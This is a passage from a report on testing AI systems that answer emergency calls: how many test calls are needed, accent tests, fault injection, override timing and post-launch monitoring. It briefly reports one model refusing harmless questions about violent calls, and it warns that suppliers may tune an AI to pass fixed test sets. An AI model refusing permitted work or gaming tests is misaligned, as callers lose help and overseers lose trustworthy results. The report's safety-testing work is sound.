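- **Violent or disturbing calls.** Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, although the questions were harmless. Real callers describe stabbings and overdoses, so a refusal should count as a failure.
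- **The settings used on live calls.** Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% on the stricter measure when it reasoned at length and 8.0% when it did not. An AI on the phone has only seconds to reply, so results from a supplier's slower settings may not apply.

### How many error-free calls are enough

Suppose an AI fails on a share p of calls. The chance that it gets through n independent test calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the centre needs enough error-free calls to bring that chance down to 5%:

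(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate below one in 1,000, this means about 3,000 calls without a single failure. An AI that really failed once in 1,000 calls would still pass such a test one time in 20. The centre can allow a failure or two if it decides to do so beforehand and makes the test longer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Calls with no failures | Calls with one failure | Calls with two failures |
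|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The test calls have to differ from one another and be typical of the calls the AI will handle. Playing 100 recordings 30 times each does not test 3,000 calls, because an AI that passes a recording once will probably pass it again. If the supplier corrects the AI after a failure, the centre should start again with new calls, because the supplier may only have taught it to pass the old ones.

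A program that makes one test call every five minutes takes ten and a half days to make 3,000 calls. Waiting for 3,000 real emergencies would take 300 days on a line that receives ten a day, and the supplier would probably have updated the AI by then. The centre should repeat the test after each update to the model, its instructions or its connection to the phone system, because any of these updates can change the results.

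Testing can't realistically show that the AI alone is extremely reliable. At Arlington, a failure rate of one in 1,000 emergency calls would mean about 79 failures a year. Showing that an AI would fail less than once a year there would take about 236,000 calls without a failure.

A bypass greatly reduces the number of test calls needed to show that the system is reliable. If the AI fails on fewer than one call in 1,000 and the bypass rescues at least nine in ten of those callers, fewer than one caller in 10,000 gets no help. Testing the bypass takes only 29 successful rescues in a row. The two tests together need about 3,030 calls, compared with 30,000 for an AI without a bypass, although the confidence that both claims hold drops to about 90%. The 29 rescues should cover both breakdowns and mistakes that the AI made in earlier tests.

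### Accents and silent callers

An AI can score well overall and still serve one group of callers badly. Suppose 5% of callers have a particular accent, and the AI fails 15% of them but only 0.26% of everyone else. It would still be 99% accurate overall. Each group therefore needs its own test, with about 300 error-free calls to rule out a 1% failure rate.

The groups should include people with strong local accents, people who learned English as adults, children, and callers whose speech is slurred. Slurred speech matters especially because it can be a sign of a stroke. Real recordings are best, if the centre is allowed to use them. Actors tend to exaggerate accents, and computer-generated voices are cheap but often clearer than a frightened person on a bad line.

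Testers should check that callers who say nothing always reach a person. They can try an open line with breathing, a television, a tapping finger or an argument in another room. An AI may mistake the television for the caller and respond to it. In Britain, silent callers on mobile phones can press 55 to show that they need help, so a centre there should check that its phone system still registers key presses while the AI is speaking.

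Many silent calls come from phones in pockets, and sending them all to people takes staff time. The centre should measure how much during the test. If it learns this only after launch, it may be tempted to let the AI end silent calls.

### Switching the AI off and breaking parts of it

Switching the AI off tests the bypass, the queue and the staff together. The centre can use simulated callers to bring the load up to its usual peak before trying the test on a real busy evening. Every caller who was talking to the AI should reach the queue, and urgent callers should reach a person within a time limit set beforehand. The test should last at least an hour, because a backup can cope at first and then struggle when people ring again, as BT's did.

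Testers can also make the AI slow or partly dead, one fault at a time, on a copy of the system. With the time limits suggested earlier for the bypass, the tests could look like this:

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The AI takes 4 seconds to reply | The call continues |
| The AI takes 6 seconds to reply | The phone system moves the caller to a person after 5 seconds |
| The AI announces a transfer but does not make it | The phone system makes the transfer within 3 seconds |
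| The speech recogniser returns blank text | The caller reaches a person, like any silent caller |
| The location service returns an old address | The screen shows the address as out of date, and someone asks the caller |
| One reply in 30 fails | Each affected caller reaches a person, and staff receive an alert |

The last fault is worth including because it is too small to trigger a monitor set to alert when 4% of requests fail. Testers should then repeat the same faults while the queue is full, because a timeout that works when the system is idle may send callers to a queue that has stopped accepting them.

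### Timing the override with ordinary staff

The staff who will use the override should take this test during an ordinary shift. A supplier's trainer who knows where the mistake will come can press the button far faster than a call-taker at the end of a night shift. Staff should know that they are in a training session but not which call contains the mistake, and they should have other work to do during the test.

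The centre times each attempt from the moment the AI makes its mistake until the caller is safe. In the gas leak example, the call-taker had 22 seconds once the centre kept the line open for longer. If 59 call-takers in a row correct the mistake within that time, the centre can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such attempts would succeed. If one person made all 59 attempts, the result would apply only to that person. A small centre can spread the attempts over several months and several kinds of mistake.

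If people take too long, the AI should wait longer before ending a call, or lose the power to end that kind of call.

### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch cover only the kinds of caller that testers thought to imitate. In Europe, suppliers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them in use, and the Commission has to publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. A centre also needs its own checks, since it can compare the AI's decisions with what happened to the caller.

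Suppose an update raises the failure rate from one in 1,000 calls to one in 100. If staff check 100 randomly chosen calls a week, they have a 63% chance of finding a failure in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. Checking 300 calls a week would raise the first-week chance to 95%. At three minutes a call, this would take 15 hours a week, and reserve staff could do it while they wait.

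Random checks are a slow way to find rare mistakes, so the centre should also look where mistakes are likely. It could review every case where someone rang 911 again within an hour of the AI ending their call, or where a crew found a patient much sicker than the AI's notes suggested. The centre should also run a set of test calls every night, with some new ones each time so that the supplier can't tune the AI to a fixed set.

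The approval should specify the version of the software, the calls it may take and the results that would stop its use. For example, one missed cardiac arrest could suspend the AI's authority over medical calls until someone has reviewed the case. Such a rule is much easier to agree on before launch than after the centre has come to rely on the time the AI saves. Whoever chose the supplier should not sign the approval.

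### When AI must not be a single point of failure

None of these laws or standards specifies when callers may depend on an AI alone, so the following conditions are a proposal. If harm could occur before the AI is repaired and the caller has no other route to help, the AI must have a bypass. If the AI can fail silently or shares a cause of failure with its backup, the centre should not count that backup as a bypass until the problem is fixed.

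| Condition | Test | The arrangement passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes faster than repair | Compare the longest outage in the past year with the time in which the most urgent caller would come to serious harm | The outage was shorter |
| The caller has no other route | Stop the AI during calls from 59 volunteers who don't know the system | All of them reach a person within a minute, without advice |
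| Failure can be silent | Break each of the AI's functions in turn without telling staff | The bypass starts within a minute every time |
| The backup shares the AI's causes of failure | Switch off each service that the AI uses, one at a time | A test call still reaches a person every time |

Almost every line fails the comparison of harm with repair, because somebody will eventually ring even a towing line about chest pain, and any outage is too long for that caller. Such a line can still be acceptable if the caller can easily reach 911 or press a key for a person. The network and the call-takers are also single points of failure, but a centre can't answer calls without them, whereas it can choose where to put an AI. In the example chain with no bypass, the AI added nearly 44 hours of outage a year to the five that callers already faced.

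Unlike people in danger, volunteers are calm, have both hands free, and know that nothing bad will happen if they fail. Their success therefore doesn't prove that a stroke patient would find the other route. The test is still useful for rejecting bad designs, because a route that calm volunteers can't find won't help someone in a panic.

The condition about silent failure covers only functions that have broken down, such as transfers. Individual mistakes are left to the checks after launch. Applying the condition to them would rule out AI completely, since any AI can give a wrong answer without warning, as can a tired call-taker. Where one unnoticed mistake could kill someone, it is safer to let the AI add help but not withhold it.

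The AI and its backup cannot be completely independent, because both usually lead to the same call-takers in the same building. Even AI from different companies can share a weakness. In one set of questions in Google's exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they came from three companies. The centre should separate what it can, and record what the two routes still share and who accepted that risk.

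The most serious objection to all four conditions is that where calls go unanswered, refusing an AI can also lead to deaths. Suppose a centre receives 100,000 emergency calls a year and 5,000 callers give up before anyone answers. An AI with no bypass is down 0.5% of the time and sends 1% of its other callers to the wrong place, so it fails about 1,500 callers. If everyone else got help, which is a generous assumption, even this badly designed system would fail about 3,500 fewer callers a year than the centre does now. Delaying it for three months while engineers built a bypass would leave about 875 more people without help.

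Such a centre should be able to start without a perfect bypass by using an AI tool that talks only to callers on hold, provided they keep their place in the queue and the AI never tells them to hang up. If the AI breaks down, these callers are still waiting for a person, as they would have been without it.
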